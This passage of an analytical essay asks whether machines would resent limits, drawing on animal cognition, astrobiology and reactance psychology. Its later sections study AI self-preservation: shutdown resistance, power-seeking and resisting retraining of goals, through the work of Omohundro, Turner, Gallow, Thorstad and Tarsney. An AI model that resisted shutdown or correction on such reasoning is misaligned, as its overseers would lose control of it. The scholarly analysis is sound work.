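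The other similarity Mill relied on was behaviour. Babic and Wilson point out that similar behaviour supports the analogy only if it plausibly has the same cause. If Mill had learned that a hidden puppeteer was moving the people around him, their winces would no longer have been evidence of pain. Language models talk like us because developers built them to imitate human language. Babic and Wilson give the example of a "yap score" that OpenAI used to keep its o3 model from rambling, so that it would seem more trustworthy. Once we know this, the model's concise answers don't tell us much about its character.

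That leaves the internal organisation of the system, which Babic and Wilson think we can't know well enough to compare with ours. Some methods for explaining a model's output change the input and see how the output changes. If a college's system rejects Henry, we may find that he would have got in with a test score of 1400 instead of 1200, but a higher grade average might have worked too. Neither fact shows how the system reached its decision. Other methods fit a simpler model to the output. Babic and Wilson compare this to explaining why Alice is late for class by saying that she may have overslept, when a traffic jam would also fit the facts.

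A good reply is that researchers can also change a model's internal states directly, as Cameron Berg and his colleagues did when they injected pain-like patterns into language models. This tests whether a particular state has a particular effect, rather than just finding an explanation that fits the output. Babic and Wilson could answer that this still doesn't show that the state is conscious. That seems right, but it matters much less for a behavioural trait, where we need to know only what triggers the state and what it makes the machine do.

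The requirement that the causes be the same does apply to behaviour. If a machine objects to a curfew for the same reason as a teenager, we can use what we know about teenagers to predict how it will react to a spending cap, but not if its reason is different.

Babic and Wilson also say that the failure of the analogy doesn't show that AI systems lack consciousness. We began from our own case only because it is the one we have access to, and there is no reason why every conscious thing should resemble us. In the shared-cause formula, a failed analogy lowers *s* but doesn't change *b*, so even if *s* is 0, the probability of the trait is *b*.

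### Aliens and mimics

Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober think we should treat aliens and robots differently even if they behave equally well. *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (2026) gives one argument about each.

The argument about aliens concerns "behaviorally sophisticated" beings, which are capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation. Schwitzgebel and Pober assume that such beings have evolved, or will evolve, independently at least a thousand times in the observable universe, or about once per billion galaxies. If we were the only conscious ones among them, we would be inexplicably lucky, as if we were at the exact centre of the universe. They conclude that we should assume by default that sophisticated aliens are conscious, unless we find a specific reason to doubt it, such as discovering that their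 insides are solid wood.

One objection is that only a conscious being could notice that it was lucky to be conscious. Suppose there are a thousand sophisticated species. If we could have been any of them, our being conscious favours "all are conscious" over "only one is" by 1,000 to 1. But if nobody can find themselves in a species without consciousness, we were bound to be conscious on either hypothesis, so our being conscious favours neither. In response, Schwitzgebel and Pober suggest defining observers by their behaviour, so that a species without consciousness would still count. The argument then depends on that definition, and it's not obvious that we could have been creatures with no experience at all.

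Even if the argument works, it may support few conclusions about machines. *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* builds on it to argue that if there are at least a thousand sophisticated species, made of substantially different materials, and some of the differently made ones are conscious, then consciousness is possible in different materials. That would remove one objection to conscious machines, but it wouldn't mean that any particular machine is conscious.

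The argument also doesn't carry over to aversion to constraint. Schwitzgebel and Pober restrict it to properties that are "few and special", because otherwise it would lead us to expect aliens to have ten fingers or like music. They think consciousness qualifies because it is strikingly important, and some philosophers regard it as the most valuable thing in the universe. Disliking curfews seems closer to liking music than to being conscious. The engineer can still give the human example the modest weight that Laplace's rule allows, but she can't argue that humans would otherwise be suspiciously lucky.

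Their argument about robots starts from mimicry in nature. Monarch butterflies are toxic, and predators learn to avoid their wing pattern. Viceroy butterflies have a similar pattern because predators avoid it. The monarch's pattern is a sign of poison, but we can explain the viceroy's without assuming that the viceroy is toxic. It might be, but its pattern isn't enough to show it. A toy that says "hello" is a mimic in the same sense. It makes the sound because children will hear it as a greeting, not because it intends to greet anyone.

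Schwitzgebel and Pober think that language models are mimics, because developers train them to produce text like ours for people who will read it as meaningful. We therefore can't infer consciousness from their words as we would from a person's. A child who repeats a new word for an object differs from a mimic because the child says it on noticing the object. The mimicry argument doesn't prove that a mimic lacks the hidden feature its behavior suggests, since the easiest way to imitate a feature is sometimes to have it. For example, the obvious way to act for a long time as though one had a long-term memory is to have one. The argument also wouldn't apply to models that learn mainly by acting in the world.

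*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) argues that if a mimic is indistinguishable from a person in every interaction, we can treat the two differently only by relying on something outside the interaction, which the paper takes to be a metaphysical commitment. It adds that anyone who is agnostic about the mimic should be agnostic about other people too. But a thing's history is outside the interaction and is still ordinary evidence. Someone who knows that a butterfly hatched from a viceroy's egg has a good reason not to infer from its wings that it is poisonous. We share ancestors with other people but not with the mimic, so on Sober's analysis our own case is evidence about other people even if it isn't evidence about the mimic.

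The mimicry argument applies fully to a machine's talk of wanting freedom, which it may have copied from people. It applies less well to what the machine does, because reactance and instrumental resistance are themselves ways of behaving. A system that keeps finding its way around limits has a disposition to do so, even if it learned this by imitation. But a mimic might resist only where a person in a story would. To test how far the disposition extends, an experimenter could impose a kind of limit that people have hardly ever written about and see whether the machine resists that too.

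## Separating local history from general causes

The engineer can't estimate *s*, the probability that her machine has whatever makes humans averse to constraint, until she knows what that cause is. The machine may well lack the cause if it is an accident of human history, but probably has it if it would affect any mind. Biologists face the same difficulty. *The "Hard Problem" of Life* (2016) observes that it is hard to separate life's accidental features from the law-like ones that all life would share, because we have only one sample.

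### One sample of life

For nearly two thousand years, natural philosophers assumed that living things regularly arose from non-living matter, so each new kind of creature could serve as a fresh test of any general claim about life. In the nineteenth century, Louis Pasteur discredited this idea and Charles Darwin traced species back to earlier species. If all known life descends from one ancestor, its many forms are a single sample. The philosopher of biology Carlos Mariscal tells this history in a chapter of Dick's *The Impact of Discovering Life Beyond Earth* (2015).

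In *The Problem with Agnostic Biosignatures* (Cleland, 2022), the philosopher Carol Cleland argues that we can't generalise to all life from the single example of life on Earth, especially when we have reasons to suspect that it is unusual. Biochemists have found that life could have used at least somewhat different molecules. Since Aristotle, biologists have also built most of their theories on plants and animals, which are fragile and evolved late, even though most life is microbial. In *The Quest for a Universal Theory of Life*, Cleland calls this "an unrepresentative subsample of a single example of life".

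In an example that Mariscal retells, Cleland imagines a scientist who has to work out the essential features of mammals but has only seen zebras. She may conclude that all mammals have hooves and stripes and walk on four legs, and she may ignore mammary glands because only female zebras have them. She cannot learn which of zebras' features other mammals share by studying only zebras, however long she does so.

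Cleland thinks it is far too early to say that no universal theory of life exists, and she wants biologists to look for life with a separate origin. She recommends searching for anomalies, things that resemble familiar life in some ways and differ from it in others, because people tend to force what they find into categories they already have. Astronomers recorded Uranus as a star before William Herschel noticed that it had a disk and moved. Herschel then took it for a comet, since he didn't expect a planet beyond Saturn. Someone who expects a machine's resistance to look like a teenager's could similarly mistake an unfamiliar kind of resistance for a software fault.

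### Mariscal's grades of justification

Mariscal agrees that we have one sample, but he thinks we can still generalise from it if we look at why a claim is true. He compares two claims:

- All life uses the same genetic code.
- All life stores its hereditary information digitally, in some code made of separate symbols.

The genetic code is a table that matches the 64 possible three-letter sequences of DNA to 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Nearly every organism uses the same table. Francis Crick explained this by shared history. Once early organisms had built many proteins with one table, any change to it would have put wrong amino acids into many of them at once, which would often have been fatal. Mariscal compares such a change to swapping two letters on a keyboard, which spoils every message typed afterwards. Our table is better than most at limiting the damage from errors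 (one estimate puts it ahead of 99.97% of the alternatives), but thousands of others would do just as well, and life could easily have ended up with one of those if it had started again.

The argument for digital inheritance doesn't mention Earth's history. Mariscal imagines photocopying a poem, then photocopying the copy, and so on until the specks make it unreadable. Suppose an organism stores information as a quantity between 0 and 1, and each copying adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The typical total error grows with the square root of the number of copies, so after 10,000 copies it is 0.01 × 100 = 1, as large as the whole range. If only 0 and 1 are allowed, each copying can restore the value to whichever is nearer. An error then survives only if it exceeds 0.5, or 50 standard deviations, which practically never happens.

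This reasoning should hold on any planet where life has to pass on information faithfully for a very long time. It doesn't rule out some analogue inheritance alongside the code, and Mariscal thinks some organisms on Earth have it.

He sorts the possible justifications for a biological claim into six grades, which he labels with vowels:

| Grade | What the claim rests on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a | Logic, geometry or probability | A bigger cell of the same shape has less surface for its volume |
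| e | Laws of physics or chemistry | All organisms face entropy |
| i | Principles of evolution | Life needs a digital code for faithful inheritance |
| o | The starting conditions of the planet or universe | Cells have membranes suited to liquid water |
| u | Later accidents of history | All life uses our genetic code |
| y | What else is in the system now | Hares become scarcer when lynxes are common |

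A claim is only as general as the least general premise in its justification. Mariscal accepts a claim as part of universal biology if its justification uses principles of evolution and no accidental facts about Earth.

The test can give different answers for two traits that always occur together. In *Universal Biology*, Mariscal (2014) uses the cell membrane as an example. Its molecules have one end that attracts water and one that repels it, so in water they form a double layer by themselves. Every cell on Earth has both this kind of membrane and a physical boundary. In a sea of liquid methane, the membrane wouldn't form in that way, but an organism would still need a boundary between itself and its surroundings.

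In reply to the zebra example, Mariscal argues that mammals are a historical accident, a group whose members have nothing in common except their descent. It isn't surprising, then, that someone who has only seen zebras can't tell what defines the group. But she could work out that vision is an adaptation and that zebras get their energy from grass, and she could expect similar animals under similar pressures to develop similar adaptations. She would know something about animals elsewhere, though not what she had set out to learn.

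This is a good answer to the claim that one sample can teach us nothing. But Cleland still has a strong objection, because the test works only if we have the right explanation, and someone with one sample may have the wrong one. Mariscal's own discussion of ageing illustrates the problem. To a casual observer, all organisms seem to grow old and die. If they age because mutations build up, we should expect ageing wherever there are mutations, but if they age because some genes that help organisms when young harm them when old, life with a different chemistry might not age at all. Biologists have several other theories of ageing, which would apply to different ranges of life, and the pattern on Earth fits more than one theory.

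### Molecules that failed

In *But We Have More Than One Example …* (2022), the chemist Steven Benner disputes the premise that we have only one. Chemists have made about a thousand alternatives to DNA. Some are fatter or thinner than the natural molecule, and some have six or eight letters instead of four. A number of them can store information and pass it on with errors that are themselves copied, which is what evolution needs. Others do nothing useful and, for example, just drop out of solution as a solid.

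Benner uses these successes and failures to infer two requirements for any molecule that carries hereditary information in water. Its backbone must have a repeating electric charge, and its building blocks must be interchangeable in size and shape. The repeating charge lets a mutation change the information without much changing how the molecule behaves. The matching shapes make copying errors rare. He also draws on physics unrelated to genes. Erwin Schrödinger predicted the regular shape a decade before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

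*Cleland & Grinspoon response to Benner* (2022) argues that laboratory organisms copy familiar life too closely to count as a second example of life. An old BMW rebuilt with plastic parts in place of rubber ones is not a new type of car. Similarly, biochemists who alter a bacterium change a few selected parts and keep the rest of its machinery. The objection would not apply to a microbe built from scratch out of different molecules.

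In a second reply, *Synthesis has explored the universe of possible Darwinian informational biopolymers* (Benner, 2022), he says that he never claimed to have made a second example of life. His main evidence is that over 30 years, he and other chemists have made hundreds of molecules without the repeated charge, and others without the matching building blocks, and none could support evolution.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Cleland and Grinspoon seem right that nobody has produced a second kind of life. But Benner removes a feature and sees what stops working, which is a better way to find out what the feature does than studying natural organisms for longer, since they all have it. A thousand molecules are still a tiny fraction of those possible, so he has to rely on chemical theory for the rest, and he limits the conclusion to water.

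Humans are like natural DNA in this respect. Every person we could study is evolved, social, raised in some culture and able to learn from reward. We can't learn which of these produces our aversion to constraint by watching more people, because we never see one without the others.

### Four explanations of the same dislike

Suppose that people do resent limits for their own sake. We can sort the possible reasons roughly as Mariscal would:

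| Why people resent limits | What the explanation rests on | Which minds it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| They learn to from their upbringing and their society's stories | Accidents of human history | Humans, and anything that learns from them |
| Their ancestors lived in groups where a rival's control cost them food and mates | The history of our lineage | Social animals with similar rivals |
| Animals that struggle free survive more often | Principles of evolution | Most evolved animals |
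| Having a choice usually pays, so learners come to value it | Probability and facts about learning | Anything that learns from reward |

Someone could add that limits get in the way of almost any goal, but that would explain only instrumental resistance.

The explanation from culture fails Mariscal's test. The explanation from rivals also fails, unless we rewrite it as a claim about every social species that has such rivals. The explanation from survival passes because it uses no facts about Earth in particular. But Mariscal designed the test for life elsewhere in the universe, and the engineer is asking about a machine. A principle that holds for everything that evolves may not hold for a machine, which didn't evolve. To infer from a general law that a machine will have the trait, she would need an explanation that doesn't require natural selection, such as the one from reward.

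A machine can also acquire a purely local trait from human writing, without any general law. Chatbots speak English because they learned from people who do, even though English is an accident of history that we wouldn't expect to hear on another planet. If people pick up their resentment of limits from one another's stories, a system trained on those stories might pick it up too. Local history may therefore tell us quite a lot about language models, even though it is the explanation that tells us least about aliens. Cleland and Grinspoon's point about the rebuilt BMW also applies, since a machine made largely from human writing isn't an independent example of a mind.

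### How people react to a lost freedom

In the 1960s, the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who see a freedom under threat may do the forbidden thing or think worse of whoever forbade it, a response he called reactance. They must first believe they have the freedom, so nobody feels reactance about being unable to breathe underwater. If the theory applied to machines, a limit present from the start might provoke much less resistance than one a developer added later.

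According to *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames*, early reactance researchers held that they could not measure reactance directly and had to infer it from its effects. Many researchers now measure it by asking people about their anger and negative thoughts. *Narcissistic Self-Regulation and Norm Framing in Everyday Playground Encounters* reports that recent meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, support the link between a perceived threat to freedom and reactance.

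*When Visual Communication Backfires* reports the size of the effect in one study of persuasive images. Viewers who saw a threat to freedom as one standard deviation larger had reactance 0.38 to 0.49 standard deviations higher, depending on the kind of image. Viewers with more reactance also rated the image less effective, by 0.21 to 0.52 standard deviations. These are moderate relationships between people's answers to different questions, and they don't establish how hard anyone would work to get a freedom back.

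Not every restriction has a clear effect. *Turning Restriction Into Change* describes an experiment in which people read about an environmental initiative that was either voluntary or mandatory. The average reactance score was 2.13 for the voluntary version and 2.28 and 2.51 for two mandatory versions. Neither mandatory score was significantly different from the voluntary one. This is only weak evidence that the rules caused no reactance, because the experiment wasn't very sensitive. The larger difference was 0.38, with a standard error of 0.21. If the true difference were that size, an experiment with the same precision would fail to reach significance more than half the time.

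People react against lost freedom, but how strongly depends on the person and the rule. The studies also rely mostly on self-reports, and a machine's answers to the same questionnaires would be very hard to interpret.

### Choosing to have a choice

Other researchers have studied whether people value choice itself. *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* describes the usual two-stage method. The subject first picks between a "free" option and a "forced" one. A subject who picks "free" then chooses between two actions, while one who picks "forced" must perform the action the experimenter requires. If subjects prefer "free" even when both options lead to the same reward, they seem to value the choice apart from the reward.

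People show this preference even when the rewards are imaginary. *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* adds that humans and other animals prefer to choose even when choosing takes more effort and doesn't improve the outcome. Many psychologists connect this with a need for control over one's life. *Choice enhances touch pleasantness*, for example, cites Leotti and colleagues for the view that a sense of control matters for personal satisfaction. It also describes experiments in which people came to like an option more after choosing it, an effect that can last for years.

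A mind might come to value choice because having options raises the average quality of what it gets. Suppose that two meals each have a quality between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Someone who has to eat a particular meal gets an average quality of 1/2. Someone who can look at both and take the better one gets 2/3, and with *n* meals the average rises to *n*/(*n* + 1). This advantage disappears if the meals are identical, but an animal that has usually done better when it had a choice may keep seeking choices even where they make no difference. *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* allows for both an inborn attraction to choice and a learned one, which strengthens when good results follow our own actions.

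That account would apply to any learner for which choosing had usually led to better results. A learner that did best by following instructions might learn to prefer the "forced" option instead.

Researchers have found the preference for free choice in rats, pigeons and monkeys as well as in people. This is the best evidence here that something like aversion to constraint doesn't require human intelligence or culture.

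The result has other explanations. An animal may pick the free-choice option because it is curious, or because trying both actions now helps it find the better one later. Even if it values choice for its own sake, this is a much milder trait than aversion to constraint. A diner may prefer a restaurant with two soups on the menu and not mind when one runs out. To show that pigeons dislike constraint, an experimenter would have to take away a choice they already had and see whether they worked to get it back.

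### Intelligence or selection

If aversion to constraint came with intelligence, we would expect more intelligent animals to have more of it. If it came from natural selection, we would expect it to vary with what helped each species survive, regardless of intelligence. The evidence from pigeons somewhat favours selection.

Tame animals support the same conclusion. Zebras are notoriously hard to tame, while people have ridden their close relatives, horses and donkeys, for thousands of years. No one attributes this difference to intelligence. A scientist who knew the horse family only from zebras would conclude that all its members resist being ridden, and would be wrong about tameness, the trait that concerns the engineer.

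Breeders can change such traits fairly quickly. The standard formula in animal breeding is

change per generation = heritability × selection difference

The selection difference is how far the chosen parents are from the average of their generation, and heritability is the share of that difference which passes to their offspring. Suppose a herd scores 50 on average for how hard its animals struggle when held. A breeder uses only the calmest animals, which average 40, and the heritability is 0.3. The next generation then averages 50 − 0.3 × 10 = 47. If this rate holds for ten generations, the average falls to 20. The formula does not require the animals to become less intelligent.

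So natural selection produces an aversion to constraint only where struggling helps an animal survive or reproduce, and breeders can select for docility instead. But a calm horse is only limited evidence that breeding has removed the aversion. Breeders may have reduced its fear of people without changing how it feels about a fence, and a rider still has to train it. Similarly, a dog that walks happily on a lead may still dig under a garden wall to get out.

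Developers keep the versions of a machine that behave well, much as breeders keep the animals that do. But a breeder is modifying an animal's evolved tendency to struggle, and we don't know whether a machine starts with any such tendency.

### The octopus in its tank

Monkeys, rats and pigeons may have inherited their preference for free choice from an ancestor they share with us. Octopuses are a better test because their large nervous systems evolved separately from ours.

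Octopuses are famous for climbing out of aquarium tanks. They might do this to look for food or a mate, or because the water is bad, so an escape doesn't necessarily mean that an octopus hates confinement. Many wild octopuses spend much of the day squeezed into a den, and they evidently don't mind a small space when they have picked it and can leave.

A keeper could test octopuses for something close to reactance by locking their lids, which would reveal more than a story about a single escape. Suppose some octopuses have always lived under a closed lid, others have been able to push theirs open, and all have the same food, water and shelter. The keeper then locks every lid. If the octopuses that have just lost their exit push much harder than the others, even when there is nothing outside that they want, they are showing something close to reactance. Habit could explain some of the pushing,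 so the keeper would also want to check whether it grows after the lids are locked rather than only fading.

If octopuses passed such a test, they would add much more evidence than another monkey could. Powell and Mariscal (2015) argue in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment* that traits evolving separately in different lineages can serve as natural experiments. Live birth, for example, has evolved in nearly 50 lineages, so it can't depend on one lucky accident. But many of the best-known cases of repeated evolution come from closely related species. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* (2015) points out that this relatedness may make similar results more likely. Close relatives start with similar bodies and genes, so they may solve a problem in the same way when a distantly related species wouldn't.

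### What the animals have in common

*Exoplanet Biosignatures* (2017) suggests that all life on Earth may count as one example of how life begins but as many examples of how evolution works, if we are careful about assuming that those examples are independent. The same goes for minds. The number of examples that animals add depends on the class we want to know about.

If the evolved minds of humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, they would count as 4/(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6 independent cases by the formula for effective sample size. With a correlation of 0.2, they would count as 2.5. An octopus would add one full case if it had inherited nothing relevant from our common ancestor.

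Even the octopus isn't an independent example when we generalize from humans to all minds, including artificial ones, because its ancestors and ours both spent hundreds of millions of years at risk of being eaten. Every other animal shares this history, so studying more animals can't show us what minds are like without it.

Some invented probabilities show the difference. Suppose the engineer starts with a credence of 0.25 in each of the four explanations of our aversion: culture, rivals, survival and reward. Suppose also that pigeons would prefer free choice with probability 0.2 if the cause were culture or rivals, and 0.8 if it were survival or reward. The experiments found that pigeons do prefer free choice, so by Bayes' rule the engineer's credence falls to 0.1 each for culture and rivals and rises to 0.4 each for survival and reward.

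She now considers two minds. One is a solitary alien that evolved and learns from reward, so it has the last two causes but not the first two. The other is a machine that nobody bred. She thinks there's a 50% chance that it picked up the relevant part of human culture, and a 50% chance that its training rewarded choice in the relevant way. If each cause is enough to produce the trait, the probability that the new mind shares ours is:

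| Mind | Before the pigeons | After the pigeons |
|---|---|---|
| Solitary alien | 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |
| Machine | 1/4 × 0.5 + 1/4 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

The finding in pigeons makes it much more likely that the alien shares our aversion, but it doesn't change the probability that the machine does. That the probability stays exactly the same depends on the numbers used, but the underlying reason is more general. The finding makes human culture a less likely cause, and culture was one of the two things the machine might have got from us. She also can't tell from the finding whether survival or reward is responsible, because pigeons have been through both. To separate those two, she needs something that learns from reward and has no ancestors that had to escape.

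## Whether pursuing goals is enough to produce resistance to limits

The engineer could also reason from goals instead of comparing a sample of minds. Limits get in the way of almost any goal, so a capable agent might resist them whatever it wants and however it came to exist. This argument applies as directly to a machine as to an octopus.

### The chess robot

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) made the argument with a robot that only plays chess. He warned that unless people design such a robot very carefully, it will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do this without ill will, because it can't play chess when it is off and can play better with more computing power. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reports that his nine-year-old nephew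 has no trouble explaining the logic to his friends.

Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives". According to *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), they are like human or animal drives in that a system acts on them unless something explicitly contradicts them. But the robot protects itself only because it has worked out that it needs to do so to play chess, whereas a thirsty animal wants water without working out why it needs it.

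The philosopher Nick Bostrom divides the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so we can't infer a machine's goals from its intelligence. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some things improve an agent's chances of achieving its goals, across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow gives Bostrom's list in *Instrumental Divergence*: survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

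Either version predicts that a machine will resist shutdown only if the machine has a goal that shutdown would set back, knows this, has some way to interfere, and wants nothing else that outweighs the benefit of interfering. Ordinary chess engines don't meet these conditions, because they choose only among chess moves and the off switch isn't part of the game.

### A tree with four outcomes

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of the argument for agents that move between states and collect a reward in each one. A small decision tree shows how the proof works. A robot first chooses whether to stay on or accept shutdown. If it stays on, it can then pick outcome A, B or C, but if it accepts shutdown, the only outcome is D, being off.

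If we know nothing about the robot's goals, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it values most. The robot stays on if that outcome is A, B or C, so the probability that it stays on is 3/4.

Counting gives the same answer. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four outcomes. In six of them, D gets the 4 and the robot accepts shutdown. Swapping D's reward with that of A, B or C in each of these six produces the other 18 assignments, and in all of those the robot prefers to stay on.

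Turner and colleagues apply the same kind of swap to much larger environments. If one set of final outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many of the shuffled rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Shutdown is often a single state that the agent can never leave, so most reward assignments favour avoiding it when there are several other places to end up. In the video game *Pac-Man*, one of their examples, the game stops in one final state when a ghost catches the player, but a player who survives can still reach thousands of others. Most ways of rewarding the game's states therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them don't resemble the real scoring system.

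### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is about optimal agents, which always find the best policy for their rewards in a finite environment that they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues concede that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. They expect their main conclusions to carry over, but this paper doesn't prove it. Turner and Tadepalli later extended the argument. According to one informal summary of the extension, training an agent on most utility functions will lead it to take actions that keep a wide range of states within reach. On a forum, Elstner disagreed with this summary, arguing that the most important part is the power-seeking itself, which the paper's appendix proves.

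The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent is patient. It maximises its average reward over an endless future, so only where it ends up matters. An agent that cares only about the next moment would compare being off with the first state it enters by staying on. If the two are equally likely to have the higher reward, the probability of staying on is 1/2 instead of 3/4, however many outcomes lie further ahead.

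Finally, the figure of 3/4 gives every shuffle of the rewards the same weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some shuffles may be more likely in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they warn that this may be hard. If a developer manages to give D the highest reward, the robot accepts shutdown, and the 18 assignments in which D isn't highest are irrelevant. Like a measure over possible minds, a count of possible rewards predicts behavior only if actual rewards resemble a random draw.

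### Desires drawn at random

Gallow grants the random draw and asks what follows from it. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assigns a random number to each way the world could be, representing how much she would like it. No world is favored in advance, and knowing one world's number doesn't help us predict another's.

In a single choice between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, however different they are. With more than two options, Gallow finds a slight bias towards acts that leave less to chance. Sia might love or hate the outcome of an act with only one possible outcome, but the value of an act with many possible outcomes is an average, which usually falls near the middle. The act with the certain outcome is therefore more likely to be either the best or the worst option. In his example with three acts, the probabilities that she prefers each act are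 38%, 33% and 29%.

This bias doesn't clearly favour survival. Gallow points out that if Sia is a new and disruptive kind of agent, protecting her life may leave more to chance than ending it. He also proves that in a single decision with *n* options, each option has a probability of at least 1/2^(*n*−1) of being chosen. If accepting shutdown is one of four options, the probability that she chooses it is at least 12.5%.

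Gallow's results are closer to Turner's when decisions have several stages. Sia tends to make choices that leave her more choices later, because she can then take the best of several outcomes. In the four-outcome tree, the probability that she does so is again 3/4. But Gallow denies that this is a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. Only one plan involves taking the safe option immediately, while many involve playing at least one round, so if her desires are random she is more likely to play. After four rounds, she would be slightly more likely to be dead than alive.

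The example works because the safe option leaves Sia with nothing more to decide. In the real world, an agent that survives usually goes on making choices, so staying alive and keeping options open will often require the same action. Gallow accepts that the two may overlap in particular decisions. He was also asked about a case where the biases he describes conflict, because an early action would lead to more choices but also more uncertainty. He replied that he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

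He does confirm one item on Bostrom's list, the tendency to preserve one's desires. Suppose Sia can let someone change her desires so that she will choose *a*, or keep them and choose between *a* and *b* herself. The three possible results are changing and getting *a*, keeping and getting *a*, and keeping and getting *b*. If each is equally likely to be the one she now likes best, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3. This matters for aversion to constraint because developers can limit a machine by retraining it.

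*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes even this result, arguing that an agent doesn't fail to take the means to its goal merely by abandoning the goal. That seems right once the agent has changed. But Sia has to decide before the change, while she still has her old desires, and she can foresee that acting on the new desires will serve the old ones badly.

### Useful things that people don't pursue

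Something can be useful to an agent without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to seek it, since he cares more about the time it would take. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) adds that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. He could use the money, but he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

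We can add a cost to the four-outcome tree. Suppose the value of each outcome is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and staying on costs the robot an amount *c*, perhaps because it has to spend effort disabling a switch. Let *m* be the value of the best of A, B and C. Staying on is worthwhile if D is worth less than *m* − *c*. Averaging over the possible values of *m* gives the probability

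∫ (*m* − *c*) × 3*m*² d*m*, from *c* to 1, = 3/4 − *c* + *c*⁴/4

| Cost of staying on (*c*) | Probability that the robot resists shutdown |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 |

A cost equal to a quarter of the range is enough to remove the tendency. Some people reply that costs will be low for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says this is assuming something about the superintelligence's desires, and the argument was supposed to work without such assumptions.

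One of Thorstad's objections to Turner's theorem is that it concerns avoiding shutdown, while people use it to predict that machines will disempower humanity. This is an important gap in the argument for catastrophe, but it isn't a problem for the engineer, who wants to know about resistance to shutdown.

Thorstad's next objection does affect her. Suppose we replace the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If there are three outcomes outside Dreamland and 97 inside it, the same counting argument gives a 97% probability that the agent will end up in Dreamland. Either developers can solve the problem by adding pointless states, or a sophisticated agent will notice that the Dreamland states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second answer, but it means that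 we can't predict what an agent will do just by counting states. The principle of indifference had the same weakness, since its results depended on how we divided up the options.

A defender of the theorem could say that the dreams should count as one outcome because people mostly give machines goals about the outside world. No dream produces real coffee, so a coffee robot has no reason to prefer one dream to another. This is a good reply, but it relies on a claim about the machine's goals rather than on ignorance of them.

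Thorstad also doubts that a machine with acceptable values has them by luck. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, most ways of reassigning these numbers among the four acts rank a crime highest, but the longer list of crimes hardly makes him more likely to commit one. He thinks the same could be true of a machine that can learn values and has had reasonable, if imperfect, training. Whether training works that well is an empirical question, and we can't answer it from the theorem or from Thorstad's comparison.

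### The option of doing nothing

The best reply to Gallow and Thorstad is *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025), which responds to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. Tarsney drops Turner's assumptions about how rewards add up over time. His agents have random goals and maximise expected utility, meaning they choose the option with the highest average value. He requires only that the random draw of goals favours no outcome beforehand, rules out no set of goals, and leaves out agents that value everything equally.

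Tarsney compares the results an agent can bring about from different positions. An agent that stays on can do nothing, which gives the same result as being off, or it can do something else. Having more options can't make the best one worse, and for some goals it makes the best one better, so a random agent is more likely than not to prefer survival. If the extra options let it improve its prospects in every direction, it is almost certain to prefer survival and will give something up or take some risk to survive. By the same reasoning, an agent would probably rather not have a spending cap, since it could always choose to spend less.

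He admits that this involves some idealisation, because doing nothing while on has to count as the same outcome as being off. The two are different for a machine that values obeying whoever is at the switch, because in one case it has disobeyed. Tarsney considers agents averse to seeking power and argues that an agent we know nothing about is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it. That preserves the overall tendency for random agents, but developers who train a machine to accept shutdown aren't choosing its goals at random.

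Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can predict, for every choice, which way a random agent will lean. In an example with four outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out any outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. A second position lets it raise any outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An easily pleased agent, which values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0, gets an expected value of 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. A demanding agent, which values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Which position offers more useful power therefore depends on the agent's goals.

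This matters less if an agent can get almost complete control, because then it can bring about nearly any outcome it wants. Tarsney therefore expects the argument to be more predictive for machines that have a good chance of near-absolute power than for machines in a world like ours, where seeking power is risky and rules out other good things, such as a quiet life.

The engineer can use the argument even if she doubts that her machine's goals are random. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that training has left its attitude to shutdown no better than random. If the four-outcome tree describes the machine's situation and resisting has no downside for it, the chance of resistance from this source alone is 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. Her cheap safeguard was worth buying at any probability above 0.05, so she should buy it if it also works against instrumental resistance.

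### Coffee and the drive to dominate

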